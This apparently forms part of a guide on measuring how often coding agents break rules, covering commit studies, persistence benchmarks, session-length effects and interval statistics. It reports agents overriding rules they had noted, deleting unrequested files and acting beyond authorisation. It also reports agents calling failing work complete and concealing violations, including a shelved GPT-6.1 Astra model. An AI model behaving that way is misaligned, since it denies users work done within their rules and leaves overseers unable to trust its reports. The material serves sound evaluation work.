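Repairs also take time and tokens, and the number of attempts is limited. TellOnce allows three revision requests per user message, shared among all the rules, then delivers the answer and records any remaining violations. With ContextCov, 29 of the 300 tasks used all five rounds, and the average time per task rose from 328 to 422 seconds. Lunghi and colleagues found that Steering used 0.9 to 1.7 times as many output tokens as unguided generation, while methods that revised whole programs used up to 24.1 times as many.

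When violations are rare, most flags can be false alarms, and an automatic check turns each one into a repair request. In a small test, TellOnce's model-based checker caught 23 of 24 violations but also flagged 2 of 24 outputs that followed the rule. At those error rates, if an agent broke rules in 3% of the cases where they applied, nearly three-quarters of the repair requests would be for work that already complied, and each could lead the agent to break something. When violations are that rare, a team may do better to keep only checks that almost never raise false alarms, such as a wrapper that blocks one exact command.

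## Do test rates hold in long sessions and real repositories?

A violation rate from a test can differ greatly from the rate in daily use. In one experiment, the same agent broke the same rule in 16% of the functions it wrote for one task and 55% for another. In a different experiment, a model's violation rate rose from 65% to 90% when the harness repeatedly prompted it to finish. A team that knows what its work consists of can adjust a test rate to match, but records of real work also have gaps.

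### Instructions in real commits

Voria and colleagues collected rule files and 6,541 agent-made commits from 268 public repositories that used Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex. They linked each commit to the version of the rule file in force at the time. A language model extracted the instructions and selected those whose effects would show in the changed files. For each of these, another model wrote ten candidate scripts to judge commits and ten pairs of made-up commits to test the scripts on. The researchers accepted a script only if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it.

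| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the rule files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, concrete and checkable from the changed files | 6,552 |
| Turned into an accepted script | 4,123 |
| Applicable to at least one commit | 2,053 |

Of the checkable instructions, 62.9% became scripts, and about half of those scripts had at least one relevant commit to check. Mean compliance was 59.8%, a violation rate of about 40%. The mean weights each instruction equally, whether it applied to one commit or to hundreds, so this rate can differ from total violations divided by total chances to violate an instruction.

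Few instructions are near that mean. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and the other 8.3% in some. Small samples explain part of this split, since the median instruction had three applicable commits and 540 had only one. But they can't explain all of it, because agents always or never followed 86.2% of the instructions with at least five applicable commits. If agents followed every instruction 60% of the time, independently at each commit, that share would be only about 9% for instructions with five commits.

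Faulty scripts could also produce such a split, because a faulty script tends to make the same error every time it runs. When one of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand, 27 didn't implement their instruction correctly. The most common fault was treating an example in the rule file, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement. The scripts also check whole files instead of only the changed lines, so an old violation can count against the agent each time it edits the file.

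Other errors make agents look more compliant than they are. Most accepted scripts report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant to the rule, and the study's filter for relevance relies mainly on file types. Voria and colleagues therefore call the reported violations a lower bound. But they also acknowledge that the overly strict scripts overstate violations and that they can't quantify the net effect, so the true rate could be above or below 40%. The study also has no baseline for how agents behave without the instructions, and some of the instructions that agents always followed may just describe what they do by default.

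### What commits leave out

A study that checks only the changed files misses most rules about how an agent works, such as "run the linter". Instructions about building and running software made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete instructions but only 2.9% of those that could be checked from files. This omission is serious because about half of the violations in SWE-CC's working runs were in the agent's steps. Security rules were also hard to test. Only 48 of 99 were turned into scripts, and 18 of those scripts had a relevant commit to check.

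Commits also omit work that people threw away. If an agent adds a package with npm and the developer tells it to start again with pnpm, only the second attempt becomes a commit. Developers may also correct code before committing it, particularly with Claude Code, which usually appears as a co-author rather than the sole author. Voria and colleagues don't measure either effect, but both probably make agents look more compliant than they were.

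The effect could be large. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 200 of 1,000 chances. Developers catch 100 of the violations, fix 60 and discard the work containing the other 40. The commits then contain 100 violations in 960 chances, or about 10% instead of 20%. The lower figure is the right one for a team that wants to know what reaches its repository. The team needs session logs to find out how often the agent breaks the rule.

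### Agents that are told to keep going

An agent that works unattended often has a harness that pushes it to finish. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects 12 open models in simulated organisations. The rules are workplace rules, such as requiring two signatures before a payment, and few concern code. In every task with a rule, the agent can fully reach the goal only by breaking the rule, so the correct response is to stop short and report back.

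In this design, persistence is something the harness adds, not a trait of the model. It has three parts:

- The system prompt keeps the harness's usual instructions to work until the task is complete.
- The user's request ends with a sentence telling the agent not to stop until the work is fully done.
- If the agent stops early, an automated message sends it back to work, up to six times.

Each automated message begins with a marker showing that it isn't from the user. Without persistence, the harness omits all three parts, and the run ends when the agent first stops.

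The rule was either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task pointed to. For each position, each model did the same 194 tasks once with persistence and once without. The table shows violation rates without persistence and then with it.

| Model | Rule in a document | Rule stated by the user |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% → 89.7% | 12.9% → 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% → 80.9% | 1.5% → 12.4% |
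| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% → 14.4% | 0.5% → 1.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Mean of all 12 models | 32.2% → 43.6% | 4.7% → 8.5% |

Persistence can do harm when the user states the rule, since the rise for Gemma 4 31B is clear. The rise for gpt-oss-120b is small and isn't significant (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +8.2 points).

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. A language model read a sample of 98 of these runs and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting. In these violations, the agents seem to have overridden the rules rather than overlooked them.

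Lee and colleagues attribute the gap between the two columns to models giving more weight to the user's instructions. That is plausible, but the user's version also states which items the rule covers. With a document rule, the agent has to work this out from the tool output, and some violations were mistakes. The benchmark also doesn't test a project rule file that the harness loads automatically, so it isn't clear which column the results for such a file would resemble.

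Half of the violations that occurred only with persistence came before any automated message, so the opening instructions were enough to cause them. In a separate test, the harness sent only the marker when an agent stopped, with no instruction to continue. Violations then differed significantly from the runs without persistence in only one of 24 combinations of model and rule position, so another turn had little effect without the instruction. Persistence nearly doubled the median number of tool calls, from 22 to 41, so part of the rise may come from agents doing more in each run.

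Each of these tasks contains a conflict, so a team can't use 89.7% as an estimate for ordinary work. If 2% of a team's tasks contained one, an agent with that rate would break a rule this way in about 1.8% of its tasks. The result shows that a team should test its agent with the same completion instructions it uses in practice. The team also can't rely on the agent's own reports to find violations, because the six models with the most violations each disclosed them in at most 9 of the 19 or 20 runs examined.

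### Do rules fade during a session?

Damon McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* covers 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper tests a rule requiring agents to put the comment `// @tracked` at the start of every new or modified function. The AGENTS.md wording study used a similar rule. In sessions without the rule, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment.

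McMillan first tested the structure of the rule file and found no detectable effect. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file. When a second file contained an instruction contradicting the rule, compliance was 64.1%, compared with 63.7% when it did not. A Bayesian analysis supports the conclusion that neither length nor contradiction has an effect. The position of the rule and the number of files might still matter, but probably by less than about 6 percentage points.

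Compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions, with each further function lowering the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. An agent that started at 80% compliance would be at about 69% ten functions later. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test it, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

Violation rates also differ widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The table shows the rates for component files, which contain the pieces of a user interface, by when in the session the agent wrote the function.

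| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 10% | 45% | 16% |
| Refactor a sidebar | 34% | 65% | 76% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 2% | 34% | 86% |

On the dashboard task, a test that stopped after three functions would have missed nearly all of the problem. But in the sidebar and dashboard tasks, compliance stayed high throughout in page and layout files, so the rate late in a session depends partly on which files the agent is writing. Agents also choose their own order of work, so they may leave small helper functions until last and omit the comment there for reasons unrelated to session length. Assigning the same functions in a random order would separate these explanations.

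These sessions were also fairly short, with a single user request and a median of 14 turns. They don't show what happens over hours of conversation, when the harness may summarise earlier text and leave out a rule.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) preregistered a test of fading. Four coding agents worked on three-step tasks in small Python repositories with a 278-word rules file. Dhuri predicted that automatic checkers would find more new problems per 100 added lines at step 3 than at step 1. The rate rose by 2.18 overall (95% interval −0.08 to 4.96), so the result was inconclusive. The rate did not change in 43 of the 51 sequences. A simpler interval, which ignores that several agents worked on the same repositories, runs from 0.11 to 4.93 and would have supported the prediction.

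Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret. Dhuri read all 31 problems that the checkers flagged in finished code, with or without the rules file, and every one was a false alarm. The agents also read the rules file at every step, so the test concerns a growing codebase more than a single long session. Dhuri planned a version that restated the rules at each step, which would have tested a remedy for fading, but never ran it.

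In the study's clearest result, one early decision affected an agent's later steps. The rules file required an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request, for any operation a client might retry. It also required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI made the key mandatory on routes where the task hadn't mentioned one. It passed only 67.7% of Dhuri's hidden tests, compared with 99.0% when it had no rules file. Every other agent's score changed by less than 2.5 points.

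In four sequences, Codex added this requirement at step 1 and the later steps inherited it. These sequences account for 11 steps that Codex reported as complete although more than half of the hidden tests failed. Counting them as 11 separate mistakes would exaggerate how often the agent goes wrong. When evaluators measure violation rates by position in the session, they should count each violation at the step where the agent introduces it and report inherited violations separately. Otherwise, later steps will look worse even if the agent makes no new mistakes.

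### One agent on different kinds of task

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on several families of tasks from 115 repositories. Most of the boundaries it tests are ones a developer would take for granted, such as not deleting files without being asked, so the results are closer to baseline rates than to residual ones. The table shows the share of tasks with each problem for GPT-5 in smolagents, an open-source harness.

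| Problem | Writing code | Managing files |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a file that nobody asked it to delete | 0% | 24.0% |
| Read too few files, or unnecessary ones | 21.7% | 41.5% |
| Didn't complete the task | 9.5% | 26.5% |
| Average of all 11 measures | 8.5% | 11.9% |

This agent never deleted files by mistake when writing functions, but it did so in almost a quarter of file management tasks, perhaps because two of the four kinds of file task involve deleting something. A team that tested it only on writing functions would miss this problem. The average over all 11 measures barely reflects the difference, rising by only 3.4 points.

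Which type of task is harder depends on the agent. With GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness, unrequested deletions also rose, from 0% to 16.5%. But this agent failed to complete 18.0% of the code-writing tasks and only 8.5% of the file-management ones, the reverse of the pattern for smolagents. A team therefore can't apply one agent's correction for task type to another agent.

### Reweighting a test to real use

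To estimate the violation rate in real use, a team can measure the rate for each kind of work and then weight these rates by how much of each kind it does:

estimated rate = sum over kinds of work of (share of real chances × violation rate in the test)

Demographers use the same method, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates between populations with different mixes of ages. The table applies it to McMillan's main set of Sonnet 4.6 sessions, where each function counts as one chance to follow or break the rule. The two teams in the table are invented.

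| Kind of work | Violation rate | Share of functions in the test | Share for team A | Share for team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small endpoint or button | 16.4% | 4.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Login system | 27.3% | 31.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Sidebar refactor | 54.9% | 34.6% | 60% | 10% |
| Analytics dashboard | 28.7% | 29.6% | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall violation rate** | | **37%** | **43%** | **27%** |

Team A's rate is 0.10 × 16.4 + 0.10 × 27.3 + 0.60 × 54.9 + 0.20 × 28.7, or about 43%. The same agent with the same rule file would have a rate of only 27% for team B. The task mix therefore also has to stay fixed when a team compares layers. If the team tested the old prompt on team A's mix and the new one on team B's, the rate would appear to fall by 16 points even if the new prompt had no effect.

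Each kind of work should be weighted by its share of the chances to follow or break the rule, not by its share of sessions. In McMillan's study, where each function was one such chance, a session on a small endpoint produced one function and a refactoring session produced an average of 17.5. If a team divides its sessions equally between the two, refactoring supplies about 95% of the functions. The correct estimate is then about 53%, while weighting by sessions would give 36%.

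The same method can account for position in the session. The team splits the functions in each kind of work into early, middle and late groups, and weights them by how long real sessions run. The team can't extend the estimate to positions or kinds of work that the test didn't cover. Small groups are also a problem, since a group with no violations in 20 chances may still have a true rate well above zero.

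Reweighting is valid only if test tasks of a given kind resemble the real ones. A team can check this by labelling a random sample of its own sessions. Reweighting can also make comparisons between agents fairer. Voria and colleagues found mean compliance of 66.0% for Copilot and 52.2% for Claude Code, but the agents' rule files contained different kinds of instructions. Given each agent's compliance rate in each category of instruction, one could recalculate both figures for the same mix of instructions and see how much of the gap remains.

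## How certain is a measured rate, and what should a report contain?

An agent that breaks no rule in 300 chances could still have a true violation rate of about 1%. If those 300 chances came from only 60 tasks, the true rate could be 3% or more. A report needs to give the number of violations and chances and show how they group into tasks, because a percentage alone leaves this out.

### Intervals near zero

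A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The usual method, which Anthropic describes in its advice on evaluations, takes the measured average and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For a violation rate p̂ measured over n independent chances,

standard error = √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

This approximation assumes that the measured rate follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable with dozens of violations but fails with very few. If an agent has 300 chances to break a rule and never does, the standard error and the width of the interval are both zero, even though the agent's true violation rate may still be above zero.

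The Wilson interval fixes this with a small change. It includes every candidate rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error now depends on the candidate rate instead of the measured rate, so it is no longer zero when the measured rate is zero.

| Violations in 300 chances | Measured rate | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
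| 2 | 0.7% | −0.3% to 1.6% | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| 30 | 10% | 6.6% to 13.4% | 7.1% to 13.9% |

The two methods nearly agree once there are 30 violations. With only 2, the normal approximation gives an interval that includes negative rates, which are impossible, and has too low an upper end. The low upper end is the more harmful error for a team deciding whether an agent is safe to use.

Readers also need to know what an error bar shows. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes AI labs for very commonly drawing bars of one standard error on each side, which give only about a 68% confidence interval. If two such bars are equally long and just touch, the two results differ by twice the standard error of either one. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, so the difference is only 1.41 of its own standard errors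 from zero (p ≈ 0.16). A difference can therefore be well within the range expected by chance even when the bars don't overlap.

### The rule of three

When there are no violations, a simple calculation gives the upper limit. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean chances in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

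because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 chances it gives 1%, and for 3,000 it gives 0.1%. The Wilson interval's 1.3% is a little higher partly because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail. Both are legitimate, provided the report states which one it uses.

To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, a team needs to test about 300 chances to break the rule if it finds no violations, 475 if it finds one, or 630 if it finds two. It should choose the number of chances before the test starts, because adding more until the upper confidence limit falls below 1% gives it several opportunities to pass by luck.

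### Chances that come in groups

The formulas so far treat chances as independent, but violations tend to cluster within tasks, as OctoBench's results showed. The design effect measures how much information the grouping costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of chances in each group and ρ is the correlation between two chances in the same group. If 300 chances come in groups of 5 with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 300 chances then provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% instead of 1%.

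The team can't estimate ρ from a test with no violations, because it can't see whether violations cluster. It could use runs with more violations, such as those without the written rules, but the correlation may differ there. Counting tasks instead of chances is more cautious. Sixty tasks without a violation give an upper limit of 5% for the share of tasks with one, whatever the correlation within a task. If every task has the same number of chances, the rate per chance can't exceed that share.

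When there are some violations, the data can supply the correction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this. Score each violation as 1 and each kept rule as 0, and let s̄ be the average score. Then

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different chances from the same task. If violations tend to occur together, most of the sum comes from positive products and the standard error grows. A bootstrap does the same job by simulation. The software library *evalci* (2026), for example, draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. Neither method helps with a clean test, since every resample of clean tasks is also clean.

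Ignoring such problems can make a measured rate look much more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. This is like treating 100 independent chances as if there were 280 to 625.

The right group can also be larger than a task. A team that wants to know how its agent will behave in new repositories should treat each repository as a group. The team may learn little from ten repositories, even if they contain many tasks.

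### More runs or more tasks

Running each task several times is an easy way to get more chances to break a rule, but each extra run adds less information. Suppose 60 tasks each supply one chance and the team runs them five times. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 300 results are worth about 100 independent ones. Even unlimited runs would be worth only 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120, so new tasks would add far more.

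*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second. Similarly, the team can measure an agent's violation rate on the 60 tasks as precisely as it likes by repeating runs, but uncertainty about other tasks remains.

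Repeated runs still help a team find out what kind of failure it has. NIST compares two groups of reasoning questions, on both of which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Results on questions about tables varied less between attempts at the same question, and more from one question to another, than results on questions about formal logic. Two rules with the same violation rate could differ in the same way. If an agent always breaks a rule in monorepos and nowhere else, the team knows where to add a check, but occasional violations in every repository are harder to target.

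### Comparing layers on the same tasks

A layer's effect is easier to detect when the team runs the same tasks with and without it. Some tasks are hard for the agent in either case, and a paired comparison removes that variation. In this invented example, the team runs 200 tasks under both conditions and records whether each run contains a violation:

| Invented figures | With the layer: violation | With the layer: clean | Total |
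|---|---|---|---|
| Without the layer: violation | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Without the layer: clean | 2 | 156 | 158 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 14 tasks whose result changed. If the layer had no effect, each of them would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability of 2 or fewer heads in 14 tosses is

(1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.0065

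Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.013.

The share of tasks with a violation fell from 21% to 16%. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 3.9 percentage points to 1.8, so the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 1.4 to 8.6 points. A test that ignored the pairing would give p ≈ 0.20, which might lead the team to drop a useful layer.

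The test here uses the task as its unit. If the team treated every chance as a separate pair, the grouping of chances within tasks would again make the result look too certain. The team would also have trouble forming the pairs, because an agent may create three chances in one run and five in the next. When tasks contain several chances, the team can calculate the pooled violation rate in each condition, take the difference, and resample whole tasks to get an interval for that difference.

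A team can check its whole procedure by comparing a configuration with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this null test on two samples from the same model. If a team repeatedly finds statistically significant differences between identical configurations, its method is faulty.

Testing many rules separately also raises the risk of a false positive. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the probability of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Holm's procedure, which *evalci* offers, corrects for this. The team sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05 ÷ 20, the next below 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. For comparisons among several models or configurations, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the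 paired test to a single test of whether any of them differ.

### How many chances a comparison needs

A team can estimate the required size of a test in advance. For two independent groups, a two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% probability of detecting a real difference,

chances per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling a 4% violation rate from a 2% one takes 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 independent chances to break the rule in each group. With a design effect of 3, the number rises to about 3,400.

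| Violation rates to tell apart | Independent chances per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,320 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 |

In each of the last three rows, the expected number of violations across both groups is about 70. At low rates, a test's ability to detect a difference depends mainly on how many violations it observes, so each layer that reduces violations increases the number of trials needed to evaluate the next. A team whose agent already follows a rule 99.8% of the time may be unable to run enough trials to test whether another layer helps.

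Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose 2.5% of tasks have a violation only without the layer, 0.5% only with it, and 1.5% in both cases. The rates are still 4% and 2%, but a paired test needs only about 590 tasks, each run twice. The reduction depends on how often the same tasks fail in both conditions, which a small pilot can estimate roughly.

A non-significant difference between two configurations doesn't show that they perform equally well. A team that wants to remove its examples to save money should first decide how large an increase in violations it would accept, say 1 percentage point, and then test whether the entire interval for the increase is below that limit.

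### What published guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on evaluating language models and agent systems. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the test, and analyse and report the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), it recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalise beyond what the benchmark tested. The guide is voluntary and focuses on what models can do, but many of its practices also suit other aspects of behaviour. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, on studies of how much AI adds to what a person can do.

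In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University asked for more attention to reliability. They recommend running each task several times (they use five) and reporting both how often violations occur and how severe they are. They also support the draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. When they used a language model to audit transcripts from their tests on a customer-service benchmark, it found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final accuracy scores didn't show.

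*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the most detailed advice on record-keeping. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. Its advice is to keep full logs, including the judge's, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all the settings. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. A shorter context could plausibly change rule-following if it cuts off part of the rule file.

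The Network formally excludes tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a test of a coding agent's violation rate is both. But it says many of its practices apply to agents. One that clearly does is tuning prompts on different tasks from those used for the final result. If a team rewrites a rule until the agent follows it on 50 tasks, the violation rate on those 50 will understate how often the agent breaks the rule on other tasks.

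As a starting point, the Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test, but notes that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. That share can be far too few items to measure rare violations. If a team has 300 independent chances for a violation and keeps a quarter of them for the final test, finding no violations in those 75 is still consistent with a violation rate of 4%.

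### A minimum report

No standard format for residual violation rates appears in this guidance, but its advice can be combined with the needs of a layer-by-layer comparison:

| Item | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Rules | The text and source of each rule, and whether it covers the agent's actions or only the final state |
| Layers | The full prompt and examples, with exact versions of the model, harness, training checkpoint and automatic checks |
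| Tasks | Their number and source, the runs per task, and whether anyone used them for tuning |
| Counts | Chances, violations and undecided cases for each rule |
| Clean-task rate | The share of tasks that the agent finished without a violation |
| Baseline | The same counts when the agent isn't told the rules |
| Detector | Its error rates in each configuration, and who labelled the sample |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, the method, and the unit treated as independent |
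| Other effects | Resolve rate, refusals and cost |

The counts matter most because readers can use them to recalculate almost everything else. If space is short, the full prompt and the results for each task can go in a separate file.

Here is the core of such a report for an invented assistant with three rules from a contributing guide. A team ran the assistant on the same 200 tasks in four configurations. All four used the same harness and the same model, apart from the training in configuration D. Nobody used these tasks to tune the prompt, choose the examples or train the model. There were no undecided cases.

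| Invented figures | A: no layers | B: rules | C: rules and examples | D: rules, examples and preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations: use pnpm | 160 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 58 of 200 | 19 of 194 |
| Violations: follow the test-naming pattern | 210 of 500 | 75 of 500 | 48 of 500 | 8 of 485 |
| Violations: don't edit generated files | 30 of 300 | 15 of 300 | 14 of 300 | 2 of 291 |
| All violations | 400 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 120 of 1,000 | 29 of 970 |
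| **Violation rate** | **40%** | **15%** | **12%** | **3.0%** |
| 95% interval | 35.8% to 44.4% | 12.1% to 18.4% | 9.4% to 15.1% | 1.8% to 4.9% |
| Tasks finished without a violation | 42 (21%) | 119 (59.5%) | 133 (66.5%) | 176 (88%) |
| Tasks with working code | 160 (80%) | 158 (79%) | 160 (80%) | 152 (76%) |
| Tasks refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Model cost per task | $0.40 | $0.41 | $0.46 | $0.46 |

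Each task gives the assistant about five chances to break a rule. The intervals use Wilson's method with a correlation of 0.25 between chances in the same task. This gives a design effect of 2, so 1,000 chances provide as much information as 500 independent ones. The cost per task excludes the one-time $2,000 cost of training.

People confirmed every violation that the detector flagged. They also read 300 randomly chosen unflagged chances in each configuration and found no missed violations. By the rule of three, the detector could still have missed violations in up to about 1% of unflagged chances. At that limit, configuration D would have about 9 more violations, raising its rate from 3% to about 4%. Configuration A's rate would hardly change.

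### Which comparisons are legitimate

Comparing A with B measures how the rules affect the untrained model. Comparing B with C measures what the examples add when the rules are already in the prompt, and comparing C with D measures what training adds to both. Comparing A with D measures the combined effect of the rules, examples, and training.

The table can't show which layer is the most effective, because training came last, when only 12 points were left to remove. Measuring the effect of training without the rules requires some of the other cells in the eight-cell design.

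Configurations B and C used the same tasks, so a paired test is a better way to judge whether the examples helped than checking whether the two intervals overlap. Suppose 31 tasks had a violation only under B and 17 only under C. McNemar's test then gives p ≈ 0.06, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a benefit. The counts for each rule, unlike the total, show that nearly all the improvement was in test names and that the examples barely reduced violations of the pnpm rule. If the team noticed this difference only after seeing the results, they should test for it again on new tasks.

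Training clearly reduced violations, but the six refused tasks gave the agent no chances to break a rule, so the measured rate in D may be too low. In the worst case, the agent would have broken a rule at all 30 of the missing chances, and the rate in D would be 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%, which is still about half the rate in C.

It is less certain whether training made the code worse. Suppose D solved 6 tasks that C failed and failed 14 that C solved. The difference isn't significant (p ≈ 0.12), but the interval runs from a loss of 8.3 percentage points to a gain of 0.3. A team that couldn't accept a loss of 5 points would need to test more tasks before switching to the trained model.

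Comparisons with another team's assistant are even weaker. A rate of 5% on that team's own rules and tasks does not show that its assistant is worse than D, because the rate depends on which rules are tested. For example, D's own rate would be 9.8% if the only rule were to use pnpm.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October, after tests of whether it stays within its limits. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

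Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* gives a similar account.

None of the three reports gives a violation rate, the number of chances the model had to break a rule, or the threshold it missed. Readers can't tell whether it overstepped on 1% or 20% of those chances, or how much worse it was than the previous model. They need the size of the difference to judge the evidence, because small differences take many chances to detect. If the older model had gone beyond its authorised scope on 0.5% of chances and the new one on 1%, detecting the difference reliably would have taken about 4,700 independent chances for each model.

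OpenAI didn't necessarily need a significant difference to justify its decision, though. For a serious violation, a developer can reasonably require evidence that the rate is below a limit before releasing a model, even if tests haven't shown that the model is worse. With a limit of 1%, a model with no violations in 300 independent chances would barely pass, and a model with one violation would fail because its true rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

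The new model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it work past obstacles. Publishing the violation rate alongside the rates of refusals and completed tasks would show whether a developer had improved one of them by making another worse.
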